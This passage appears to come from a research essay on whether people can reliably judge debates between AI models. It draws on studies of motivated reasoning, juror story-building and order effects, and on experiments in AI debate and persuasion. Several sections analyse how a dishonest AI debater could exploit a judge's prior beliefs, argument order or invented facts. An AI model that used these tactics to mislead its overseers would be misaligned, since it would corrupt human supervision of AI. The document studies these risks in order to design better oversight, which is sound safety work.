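If people judge other people's reasons more strictly than their own, they should sometimes reject their own reasons when they think the reasons are someone else's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. They asked 237 people online to solve five logic problems and explain their answers. The participants then saw each problem again with an answer and explanation supposedly from somebody else, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers told each participant that she had given an answer she had not, and presented her real answer and explanation as the other person's.

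Among those who did not notice, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for invalid answers and 41% for valid ones. A second experiment, with 174 people, gave nearly the same figures: 58% overall, 69% for invalid answers and 43% for valid ones. Its participants also gave a quick answer first and then justified it. Justifying their answers did not help them tell good ones from bad, and most kept their first answer.

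The gap between the rejection rates for valid and invalid arguments is more informative than the headline figure. People who rejected their own argument were also sticking to the answer they believed they had given earlier, and loyalty to that answer could explain many of the rejections. It could not easily explain why they rejected invalid arguments about 25 percentage points more often than valid ones. Their strictness also led them to reject more than two-fifths of their own correct arguments.

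About half the participants in each experiment said afterwards that they had noticed the switch, and the researchers excluded them. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* pointed out that those who noticed tended to have done well on the problems, so the people who remained may simply have been paying less attention. That would weaken the comparison between how people treat their own reasons and how they treat other people's. It would also mean that the strict evaluators in the study were not an especially careful group, which is mildly encouraging for recruiting debate judges.

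Trouche and colleagues link stricter evaluation of an argument to disagreement with its conclusion, whoever wrote the argument. This is a problem for debate because belief bias will lead a judge who leans towards one answer to check the debater arguing against it more carefully than the other. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments* (2024), people likewise found it harder to recognise fallacies as poor arguments when the fallacies supported their own attitudes. Defenders of the theory have to reply that the opponent will point out the flaws the judge missed, but whether this helps depends on how she responds to an unwelcome rebuttal.

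### Answers that can be demonstrated

Unlike most disputes, all these puzzles have an answer that somebody can demonstrate within an agreed system such as arithmetic or logic. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin called such tasks intellective, and tasks without a demonstrable answer judgmental. Most tasks fall somewhere between the two. Confidence counts for more towards the judgmental end. When people estimate quantities, they give extra weight to confident advisers, and on questions of perception or general knowledge, researchers can reproduce a group's decision fairly well by weighting each member's answer by her confidence.

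The garage's bill raises both kinds of question. One is whether the written quote promised a telephone call, which is close to intellective because the neighbour can read the quote. The other is whether the second part was so worn that a careful mechanic would have replaced it. That question is judgmental for her, although a mechanic might be able to demonstrate the answer to a colleague.

Laughlin and Ellis (1986) set conditions for a successful demonstration. The person who has the answer needs the ability, motivation and time to show that it is correct, and the listeners need enough knowledge to recognise a correct solution. Debate supplies a capable advocate who wants to win, so apart from its word limits it is well designed to meet the first condition, but it does much less to meet the second.

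When listeners lack the relevant concepts, the correct side of an argument can lose its advantage altogether. Stanovich and West (1999) gave people expert-written arguments for and against the accepted answers to various reasoning problems. On most problems, more people moved towards the accepted answer than away from it, but on problems about base rates, which require considering how common something is to begin with, the accepted side was no more convincing than the other. The students in Thompson and Schumann's experiment, who accepted bad arguments about matching evidence, were working on a problem of this type. Levin and Druyan (1993) found that discussion made schoolchildren worse at a physics problem that required distinguishing ordinary speed from angular speed.

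Trouche and colleagues reply that nobody should expect untrained people to discover Bayes' theorem in conversation, and that the children's wrong answer may have rested on sensible reasons. This is a fair defence of human reasoning, but it gives little support to debate, because supervisors need help most with questions whose concepts they have not mastered. On those questions, the debater with the false answer may sound more sensible.

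### Judging is not the same as discussing

In a group discussion, a member who does not follow a step can say so and ask for another explanation. The readers in the two-argument experiment could not, and 58% of those who started out wrong stayed wrong. Among the Swiss students who discussed the same puzzle, 37% finished without the right answer. The two sets of participants differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier made a more direct comparison in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*. A counter-intuitive answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show one another their answers. A debate judge receives the reasons as well as the answers, so her situation falls between these two conditions. Letting her question the debaters, as Michael and colleagues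 did, makes it more like a discussion.

Group members also usually want the same thing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* concludes that discussion helps when people have common incentives but disagree about something. Debate guarantees disagreement, which is an advantage because like-minded people tend to give one another more reasons for what they already think. But it removes the common incentive, so a debater who realises she was wrong, unlike a group member, can't say so without losing.

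Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, offer some evidence that cooperation is unnecessary. They replaced discussion of the selection task with competitive auctions, in which participants had conflicting incentives. Participants learned as much as people did in ordinary groups, which the researchers attributed to pooled information and feedback from payoffs. A debate can pool information, but when a question has no known answer, the judge gets no payoff from which she could learn that she was wrong.

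### Vigilance towards an artificial debater

Epistemic vigilance developed among people who dealt with each other repeatedly. A neighbour who lies may lose her reputation and her friends, and her listeners can remember how reliable she has been. An AI debater in a single debate has no such history with the judge. If both debaters are copies of one model and an experimenter has assigned one of them the false answer, the judge also learns nothing from comparing their general competence or intentions. She can only check each claim against her own beliefs. That works badly when those beliefs are mistaken, and a capable debater can choose premises that fit them.

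Trust may matter less than this implies. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that a speaker's standing affects how much effort people put into understanding his reasons, but not what they conclude for a given amount of effort. For example, a competent audience finds a mathematical proof equally convincing whether or not the person presenting it is honest. When they and their colleagues presented equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, the source did not seem to affect how people evaluated the arguments. A judge may then be able to use arguments from a debater she has no reason to trust. But the proof example assumes a competent audience, so the prediction again depends on whether the judge can check what she is told.

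### What critics dispute

Evolutionary explanations are easy to invent, and Mercier and Sperber acknowledge that theirs could look like a "just so story". They answer that it makes predictions that could fail, such as that people will reason better in argument than alone. Some commentators on the 2011 article accepted that reasoning may have begun as argument but held that people now also use it to reflect privately and weigh consequences. This is compatible with the theory, since Mercier and Sperber claim only that argument is what reasoning does best, much as human feet can run but are better adapted to walking. Other philosophers think that reasoning evolved to improve knowledge, but in groups whose members divide the work of finding arguments and catching errors. Debate could work under any of these accounts, provided people evaluate arguments better than they produce them.

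Another criticism in the same journal issue, with more practical importance, was that the theory conflates an argument's structure with its content. Evidence that people handle one well may not show that they handle the other well. In the puzzles about Linda and the stamp, nobody disputes the facts, and the only issue is what follows from them. But if a debater invents a plausible fact about a text the judge has not read, skill at spotting bad inferences will not help her detect it. Verified quotations give her some protection against this.

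The theory therefore supports optimism about debates that end on a step the judge can check. She does not need to be able to check the whole question, as in the debate over counting primes. The selection-task results suggest that she would accept a clear demonstration of that step even if it surprised her. But if the debate ends with two experts disagreeing about how worn a brake part looked, the theory gives no reason to expect the better-informed expert to have an advantage over the more fluent one.

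## Prior beliefs and motivated reasoning

The neighbour deciding the repair bill may have had bad luck with garages, or she may have a brother who runs one. Either could affect her verdict, but not every effect of an existing opinion is an error.

### When a prior belief is not a bias

A judge is entitled to use what she already knows. If nine garages in ten ask before doing extra work, the neighbour is right to want good evidence before concluding that this one didn't. Under Bayes' rule, she should multiply her prior odds on a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Two judges who agree on that ratio may finish with different opinions because they started with different ones, but they will move in the same direction.

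A judge can show confirmation bias without caring which side wins. She might look only for documents that support her first impression, or read an ambiguous one as agreeing with it. In motivated reasoning, she does care, perhaps because her brother would benefit, and so she is harder on arguments against the side she favours. A debater who opposes her view should be good at countering confirmation bias because he produces evidence she did not look for. Motivated reasoning is harder for him to counter because she will try to pick apart his rebuttal.

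Asking people to rate evidence makes it difficult to tell motivated reasoning from the influence of prior beliefs. Suppose a study of the death penalty has a 50% chance of being sound and reporting the truth, and a 50% chance of being worthless, with a result no better than a coin toss. It reports that the death penalty does not deter murder. Someone who was 90% sure that it does deter murder should give the study a 17% chance of being sound and lower her confidence in deterrence to 75%. Someone who was only 10% sure should give the study a 64% chance of being sound and lower her confidence to about 4%. Both have divided their odds of deterrence by three, and neither is biased, even though they disagree sharply about the quality of the study.

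### The capital punishment experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, reported the best-known evidence that people go beyond this. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with firm views, half for capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deterred murder and the other that it did not. The students saw each study's result first, then its methods and critics' comments on them.

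Supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same two studies, one of which favoured deterrence, and rated how convincing each was on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that favoured deterrence an average of 1.4 and the other −1.8, while opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1. After reading both, supporters said they had become more favourable to capital punishment by 1.5 points, and opponents said they had become less favourable by 1.7.

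If a balanced pair of arguments drives people further apart, a debate could leave a judge more attached to her mistake. When the students had seen only the bare results, both groups reported moving in the same direction, towards supporting capital punishment after one study and away from it after the other. Their views diverged only after they had read the details and criticisms, which looks especially bad for debate because criticism makes up much of a debate.

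Guess and Coppock (2020) argue that the 1979 study's design could not support its conclusion. Every student read both studies, so there was no comparison group that had read only one or neither. The students also estimated how much their opinions had changed, instead of stating them before and after. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to receive different amounts of evidence for and against capital punishment. One condition, with 118 participants, repeated the 1979 procedure.

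Analysing that condition in the old way reproduced the old result. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing and reported moving further from the other side. But when Guess and Coppock compared the randomly assigned groups, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they had received. According to their review, no replication that directly measured opinions before and after people saw the evidence had found polarisation.

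In four studies by Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), people's ratings of essays on controversial issues were substantially biased, and the attitude changes they reported showed polarisation. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) distinguished people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who had been neutral and formed a view. They regarded the first kind of change as genuine polarisation and found that it happens, but infrequently.

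Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even genuine polarisation is consistent with an unbiased evaluation of evidence. It can happen when people disagree about something that determines what the evidence means. Suppose the garage's telephone log shows a single call to the customer. A neighbour who thinks garages always ring when a car is ready will assume the call was to say so, and conclude that nobody asked permission. A neighbour who thinks garages never ring for that reason will conclude that the call was to ask permission. A debate could help both neighbours, because either speaker can raise the assumption and argue about it.

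### Resistance without backfire

*A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker. *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) found similar behaviour towards arguments about gun control and affirmative action. When participants could choose what to read, they also tended to choose sources from their own side. Attitudes became more extreme mainly among people with strong views or more political knowledge. This makes it harder to choose good judges, because a knowledgeable judge may be better at finding reasons to dismiss a sound rebuttal.

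Some researchers suggested that correcting a false belief could strengthen it, which they called a backfire effect. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for it on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants and found no correction that produced it. People generally moved towards the facts, even those awkward for their own political side.

The findings are easier to reconcile if attitudes and factual beliefs respond differently to new information. A voter can accept that a politician got a figure wrong and still support the policy. Debates about questions with a correct answer are closer to what Wood and Porter tested. There is still strong evidence that people judge unwelcome arguments harshly, but the evidence that balanced information usually polarizes them is no longer strong.

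A judge who moves toward the true answer may still give the wrong verdict. Suppose a debate triples the odds she gives to the true answer. If she began at 40%, she finishes at 67% and decides correctly, but if she began at 10%, she finishes at 25% and decides wrongly, although the debate was just as informative. If debaters were rewarded only for winning, the false side would be rewarded in the second case. Basing the reward on the judge's final probability, as in the scoring that Michael and colleagues used, would at least give the honest debater credit for raising it by 15 percentage points.

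### Judges with opposed beliefs about COVID-19

In the experiments on corrections, nobody argued skilfully for the false answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) added a debater who did in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, and selected judges by their beliefs. They chose 68 of 650 people. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

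The judges assessed factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued each debate over three rounds, and a single copy served as the consultant. The models could cite reliable and unreliable sources, and the judge could question the models. The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions.

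| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. They emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy in final accuracy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant, p = 0.2), but this was because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy.

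Among mainstream judges who began with the wrong answer, about 43% switched to the right one after debate and 42% after consultancy. Among those who began with the right answer, about 13% abandoned it after debate and 36% after consultancy. For these judges, debate was no better than a lone adviser at correcting mistakes, but it made those who were already right less likely to be talked out of their answer. Among sceptics, changes of mind did not differ significantly between the two procedures.

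These judges often changed their minds when a consultant disagreed with them. Judges who were wrong switched 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the correct answer, but judges who were right also switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for a wrong one. The 24-point gap suggests that consultants had an advantage when arguing for the truth, but the judges were still more at risk of being talked out of a correct answer than of clinging to a wrong one.

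Debate also gave judges a better sense of how far to trust their answers. The Brier score, a common measure of this, is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Rahman and colleagues also measured how far confidence moved towards the truth, counting confidence in a wrong answer as negative. After debate, confidence on this measure rose by about 15 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. After consultancy, it fell by 12.6 points for mainstream judges and rose by 6.9 for sceptics, though the rise was not statistically significant.

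After debate, 33% of mistaken judges who had been at least 70% confident changed to the right answer, compared with 62% of those with low initial confidence. Consultancy corrected 42% of the confident judges, though the difference from debate could easily be chance. Confident judges should need more evidence to change their minds, so their lower correction rate does not establish motivated reasoning.

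The comparison between debate and consultancy has a serious weakness, because practice and selection could account for some of debate's advantage. The debates took place after the consultancy sessions, and the researchers invited back only 51 of the 68 judges, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. Sceptics also began within about four points of mainstream judges, so general beliefs had little bearing on how well the judges did at first. Another claim, for example, was about whether men develop more antibodies than women, and someone who distrusts vaccines may have no particular opinion on that. The experiment showed that people with opposed views of the pandemic can both benefit from debate, but it may often not have tested those views directly.

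### Mistaken beliefs about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tied the general belief more closely to the specific question. In one example, participants first said whether supersonic aircraft capable of reliable flight had ever existed. They then chose between two statements about American policy in the 1970s, one of which made sense only if such aircraft existed, and chose again after reading a debate about the statements.

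Accuracy among the 92 people who judged a debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, although their average confidence rose by 16 points. In debate, people whose general belief was false improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but remained below 50%. Those whose general belief was true went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither subgroup's change was significant after correction.

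The debate group's initial accuracy of 41.3% calls for caution because it is worse than guessing. If some people had guessed both times, their accuracy would have drifted up towards 50% without any help from the debate. But guessing should make right and wrong answers equally likely to change, and 19 of the 54 people who began with a wrong answer switched (35%), compared with only 4 of the 38 who began with a right one (11%). Repeated guessing therefore cannot easily explain the whole improvement, though it may explain part of it. A control group that answered twice with nothing to read in between would have shown how much. The final score of 53 out of 92 is not reliably better than chance.

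Carro and colleagues do not report a direct test of debate against consultancy for human judges. They found a significant change in accuracy in one group but not the other, which does not establish that the two changes differ. A simple comparison of the groups' final accuracy, using the published counts, gives a p-value of about 0.25. Comparing the changes in accuracy gives about 0.03 before any correction for multiple tests, but this comparison favours the debate group, which started ten points lower and had more room to drift upwards.

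Their consultancy results do resemble those for mainstream judges in the COVID-19 experiment. Consultants corrected 16 of 39 wrong answers (41%), a slightly higher rate than in debate, but also talked people out of 18 of 41 correct ones (44%). In both experiments, the clearest benefit of an opponent was that fewer people abandoned a correct answer. Compared with a lone adviser, this counts as exposure, but the error the opponent prevented came from the adviser, not the judge's prior belief.

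False general beliefs did not make wrong answers noticeably harder to correct. Debate corrected 13 of 36 wrong answers from people who held such a belief and 6 of 18 from people who did not, about a third in each group. The numbers are small, but they fit the finding that people with different starting points respond similarly to evidence. In another experiment, people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly above chance, so it is unclear whether debate changed the underlying belief or only the answer.

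Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar subjects, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers, because they wanted judges with weak opinions. Few people have a reason to defend their beliefs about these subjects. The experiment shows that debate can correct ignorance and misconceptions, but it offers little evidence about judges who would be upset to learn that they were wrong.

### Models told what to believe

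Language models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so Carro and colleagues had to supply the false beliefs. They told each judge model that it held a particular belief and recorded its answers before and after a debate. The table gives the results for models given a false belief, with p-values not corrected for multiple tests.

| Judge model | Correct before | Correct after | p |
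|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% | < 0.001 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% | 0.036 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% | < 0.001 |

All five models still gave the wrong answer in most debates. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further towards the false belief, although Claude's change could be due to chance. Claude's accuracy fell more, from 14.6% to 5.6%, when the final question concerned a different part of the topic. The same drift appeared in the multi-judge experiments. When the researchers gave Claude a true belief instead, debate made it slightly more accurate. Claude seems to have taken from each debate the arguments that supported its existing belief.

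Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude. Claude's accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when its assigned belief was false and fell from 92% to 75% when it was true. Claude tended to defer to the consultant when it heard only one side, whereas in a debate it could always find support for its assigned belief.

The model may have kept giving the false answer because it was following instructions, rather than because of confirmation bias. Its instructions included the sentence "You should respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions." It was also told to ignore its general knowledge, though it could change its mind if the debate gave sufficiently strong reasons. Without an assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the right answer 85% of the time before any debate, so it evidently had knowledge that it was setting aside, unlike a person who really believes that supersonic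 aircraft never existed.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and they tried a method that does not depend on instructions with three small open models. They adjusted the models' internal activity to resemble that of a character likely to hold the belief. On its own, this barely produced the false belief in two of the three models, so it could not show whether debate corrects a belief that a model really holds. The results are more relevant to the practical question of whether a developer can safely give a judge model a point of view in its instructions and expect debate to correct it, and for these models the answer was mostly no.

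### Debaters who know what the judge believes

Carro and colleagues recorded their judges' beliefs but did not disclose them to the debaters, and the debaters in the human part of the COVID-19 experiment did not receive the judges' beliefs either. Neither experiment therefore tested the most obvious way to exploit prior beliefs, in which a debater learns what the judge believes and builds the false case on it.

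Research on one-to-one persuasion suggests how much a debater might gain by tailoring arguments to the judge. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a social or political question online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than against a human opponent who lacked them. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than a person. A newer model that knew the judge's opinions might be more persuasive, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and had only a few demographic details.

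The participants in that study were arguing for themselves, though, with no second expert to point out what GPT-4 was doing. In a debate, both sides can tailor their arguments to the judge, so the advantages should roughly cancel unless the false answer suits the judge's beliefs. The dishonest debater could then start from premises she already accepts, while the honest one would first have to change her mind about them.

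Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge debates while playing characters based on their human participants. Its accuracy was 78.5% when the debaters knew the character's background and beliefs and 77.3% when they did not, so tailoring by both sides did not visibly reduce accuracy. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, and a character in a prompt may be easier to argue with than the person it imitates.

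Hiding the judge's beliefs from the debaters would protect her only partly, because her questions can reveal them. If most of the judges in training shared a mistaken opinion, the debaters could also learn to appeal to it without being told what the judges believed.

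## Stories, order and framing in verdicts

A judge who starts with no opinion about a dispute may form one while the first speaker is still talking. That opinion can then affect how she hears the rest, much as a long-held belief would. Psychologists have studied this mainly in mock trials, where people, like debate judges, hear evidence from two opposing sides and choose between fixed verdicts.

### How jurors build a story

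Trial evidence reaches jurors out of sequence and with gaps, and the meaning of one statement often depends on several others. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, argue that jurors cope by turning the evidence into a story and base their verdict on that story instead of the original evidence.

Their story model has three stages. The juror first builds a story of what happened, linking events through causes and people's intentions. She draws on the evidence, her knowledge of similar events and her expectations of what a story contains, such as a goal, an action and its consequences. She fills gaps in the evidence with inferences. She then learns the possible verdicts and what each requires. Finally, she looks for the verdict that best matches her story. If her story has the defendant pinned against a wall, for example, she must decide whether he was "unable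 to escape", as a verdict of self-defence may require.

The neighbour judging the repair bill might imagine that the mechanic found the worn part just before closing time and, in a hurry, replaced it without ringing. Nobody has mentioned closing time, so she would have added that detail herself to explain why he didn't ring.

In *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (1996), Hastie and Pennington set out what makes a juror accept one story over another. Coverage is how much of the evidence the story accounts for. A coherent story does not contradict itself or the evidence the juror believes, fits what she knows about the world, and does not lack important parts such as a motive. Uniqueness affects her confidence, because a second coherent story should make her less sure of the first.

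An honest debater can use coverage and consistency against a false story by pointing to evidence that it omits or contradicts. The other standards depend more on the judge. A true account may seem implausible to a judge with mistaken beliefs. It may also be incomplete because nobody knows why a person acted as he did, while a debater defending a false answer is freer to invent a motive. Hastie and Pennington note that jurors find a story less convincing when it attributes links between events to coincidence, but some true accounts do involve coincidences.

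In the Simpson murder trial, the prosecution told a single story with a precise timeline. The defence had several available, including that Simpson was at home, that professional killers were responsible, that the police had planted blood and that technicians had contaminated the samples. According to Hastie and Pennington, the prosecution helped the defence by committing itself early to a detailed account of the investigation, because the technicians' descriptions of their work differed in many small ways. Their analysis is speculative and came after the acquittal, but it suggests that a detailed story gives an opponent more to attack even when the story is true, so rebuttal can penalise honest debaters too. Vagueness should help less in a debate between two answers, where the judge has to choose one and neither side benefits from a presumption of innocence.

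### The same evidence in a different order

Pennington and Hastie needed to show that stories cause verdicts, since jurors might reach a verdict first and then invent a story to justify it. In an experiment they described in 1987 and published in a journal in 1988, 130 students listened to a recorded summary of a real murder trial. The summary contained 50 statements for the prosecution and 50 for the defence, which argued self-defence. Each side's statements came either in story order, the sequence of the original events, or in witness order, the sequence in which witnesses gave them in court. The prosecution always went first. The table gives the percentage of students who chose a guilty verdict.

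| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The students heard the same 100 statements in all four conditions, but the conviction rate ranged from 31% to 78%. The order of the evidence has no bearing on whether the defendant acted in self-defence, so the votes either side gained through it fit the definition of exploitation. Evidence in a clear sequence could legitimately carry more weight if the sequence helped people understand it, but in a later experiment of the same kind, people remembered the evidence equally well however easy it was to form a story. Even if story order did improve understanding, only one side had that help in the two conditions with the most extreme results.

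Either side can present its evidence in story order. On average, this raised the conviction rate by about 21 percentage points when the prosecution did it and lowered it by about 25 when the defence did. The rate was 59% when both sides used story order and 63% when neither did, so an equally orderly story from the opponent removed most of the advantage. However, each condition had only about 32 students, so the true difference between those two rates could be 20 points or more. The experiment also had no known correct verdict, so it cannot show whether two good stories brought the students closer to the truth than two poor ones.

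Students who heard both sides in story order were also more confident than those who heard only one side or neither in that order. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, and it fits poorly with the idea of uniqueness, which implies that two coherent stories should leave a juror less certain. If the same happened in debate, two polished cases could make a judge surer of her verdict without making her more accurate.

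Jurors also differ in how readily they consider a second story. *How Well Do Jurors Reason?* describes a range, from jurors who select evidence to build a single story and ignore whatever conflicts with it to jurors who construct several stories and test each against the evidence. The single-story jurors tended to choose more extreme verdicts and to be very certain of them. They have the most to gain from hearing an opponent present an alternative story, but they may also be the most likely to ignore it.

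### How a leaning changes the evidence

Once a juror prefers a story, she may give extra weight to the evidence that fits it. Lempert (1991) suggested in *Telling Tales in Court* that this process is likely to reinforce itself, because the favoured evidence then makes the story look stronger.

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, examined this with a fictional libel case. A software company called Quest was suing an investor, Jack Smith, who had posted a pessimistic message about the company on an online bulletin board shortly before it collapsed. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether the message was well-founded and whether the internet resembled a newspaper, which libel law covered, or a telephone system, which it did not. Students rated their agreement with similar points before they knew about the case,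 and rated the points again after giving a verdict.

The main analysis covered 48 students, of whom 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. Despite this nearly even split, 75% chose one of the top two levels on a five-point confidence scale. On a scale from −5 to 5, average agreement with Quest's position rose from 0.37 to 1.42 among students who decided for Quest and fell from −0.20 to −1.56 among those who decided for Smith. Agreement on all six points also moved towards the verdict. Students who had initially found both comparisons mildly convincing later accepted one and rejected the other.

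Half of these students had also rated the points after stating a preliminary leaning but before giving a final verdict. Most of the shift had already happened by then, so they were not merely justifying a finished decision. Holyoak and Simon explain the result as a network of beliefs that strengthen or weaken one another until they form a consistent set, so the emerging verdict affects how people see the evidence as well as being shaped by it. Simon (2004), in *A Third View of the Black Box*, argues that this process, called coherence-based reasoning, inflates the apparent support for whatever decision a person reaches. Simon and Read point out in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* that it also lets people reach a conclusion from many ambiguous clues.

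To test how far such an influence could spread, Holyoak and Simon changed Smith's past. Some students read that he had a history of honest concern about the companies he invested in, and others that he had a history of harming them. Quest won 28% of verdicts in the first version and 78% in the second. Students who read the second version were also more inclined to believe that Smith's message was unfounded, that it had caused the company's collapse and that he had broken a company rule by posting it.

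But some of those judgments may be reasonable. A man who has libelled other companies is more likely to have posted an unfounded message about this one. His character clearly has no bearing on whether the internet resembles a newspaper or whether society should regulate online speech, and on those two points the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.12 and p = 0.28). So the evidence that a leaning spreads to logically unrelated points comes mostly from how students' ratings moved with their own verdicts, and less from this direct test. In a second case, about staff bonuses at a different company, Smith's character had a small effect on an unrelated issue, but the difference in verdicts was not significant.

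Spreading coherence could help debate expose a judge's biases as well as exploit them. If the customer's speaker catches the garage in one false statement, the neighbour may become more sceptical of its other claims, including some he had no time to answer. In further experiments, *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* found that when people changed their preferred verdict, their view of the facts changed to match. A judge who changes her mind for a good reason may therefore not need a separate rebuttal of every point. But if the lecture on brake calipers wins her over, she may also read the written quote more favourably to the customer.

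People may not notice that their ratings have shifted. In a small follow-up, Holyoak and Simon asked 18 students to recall the ratings they had given two weeks earlier, before reading the case. Smith's supporters remembered an average of −1.32, but it had been −0.30. The difference in recalled ratings between the two camps was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Still, the result is another reason to record a judge's opinion before a debate. The shifts may also be temporary. Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, cite research in which the shifts disappeared after some time, although a debate judge normally gives her verdict straight away.

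### Leaning before the evidence is complete

Carlson and Russo (2001) tracked verdict leanings as they formed in two experiments, one with 248 students and one with 148 prospective jurors at a Wisconsin courthouse (American Psychological Association, *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict*, 2001). As participants read case materials and witness statements, they marked which side each piece of evidence favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards and how confident they were that it would win.

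The researchers looked for predecisional distortion, a tendency to interpret new evidence as favouring whichever side is already ahead. They found some in 75% of the students and 85% of the prospective jurors. These percentages probably overstate how common the bias is, because random variation in people's ratings would have put some of them in the biased group anyway. It is more telling that distortion increased with confidence in the leading verdict and was about twice as large among the prospective jurors as among the students. The students had first watched an official 20-minute video telling jurors not to form hasty opinions, and the courthouse experiment used the same method.

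Small distortions can accumulate. Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 60% chance that the garage is right, and then hears two witnesses whose evidence is neutral. If her leaning makes each seem to favour the garage by odds of 3 to 2, her estimate rises to 69% after the first and 77% after the second, when it should have stayed at 60%. *Predecisional Information Distortion and the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Early Preferences in Choice* describes how a tentative preference can lead in this way to the decision it favours.

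Repeatedly asking people which side is ahead might itself encourage them to take sides. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* tested this with 223 people making risky choices. Removing the questions did not significantly affect their final choices, so the questions probably do not create the preferences.

A persuader can also order information so that one side takes an early lead. In *Leader-Driven Primacy* (2006), Carlson, Meloy and Russo used the first piece of product information to make one of two brands the early favourite. This biased people's evaluation of later information and made them more likely to choose that brand, even when it was the worse one. A debater with the wrong answer may therefore gain by opening with the best point for it. An honest debater can also open with their best point, but only one of the two can speak first.

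### The first word and the last word

Predecisional distortion gives an advantage to the side that speaks first, an effect called primacy. In other experiments, the most recent evidence has the most influence (recency). Hogarth and Einhorn developed the belief-adjustment model in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992) to predict when each would occur.

In the model, a person adjusts her belief after each new piece of evidence, and the size of the adjustment depends on what she currently believes. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast effect: the stronger a belief is, the more unfavourable evidence reduces it and the less favourable evidence adds to it. Let *S* be the strength of the belief, from 0 to 1, and *e* the strength of the new evidence. In a simple version of the model,

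- favourable evidence changes *S* to *S* + *e*(1 − *S*);
- unfavourable evidence changes *S* to *S* − *eS*.

Suppose the neighbour's belief that the customer owes the full bill starts at 0.5, and both speakers present evidence of strength 0.6. If the garage goes first, her belief rises to 0.80 and then falls to 0.32 when the customer replies. If the customer goes first, it falls to 0.20 and then rises to 0.68. Either way, she sides with whoever spoke last. Under Bayes' rule, equal and opposite pieces of evidence would cancel in either order and leave her at 0.5.

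A second round in the same order does not remove the order effect. Her belief rises from 0.32 to 0.73 after the garage speaks, then falls to 0.29 after the customer does. Order makes no difference when all the evidence points the same way. Two items favouring the garage, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.3, raise her belief to 0.86 whichever comes first.

The model predicts recency when people update their beliefs after each of a few conflicting items. It also predicts recency when people judge only at the end but the evidence is too complicated to combine in one step, because they then update as they go. It predicts primacy when people judge short, simple evidence only at the end, because they start from the first item and adjust too little for the rest. Primacy should also occur when there are many items, since people pay less attention to the later ones.

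Most debates consist of a few complicated, conflicting speeches, so the model predicts an advantage for the last speaker. Irving and colleagues suggested asking for the judge's opinion after every statement to detect swings, but this could make the swings larger by encouraging her to update each time.

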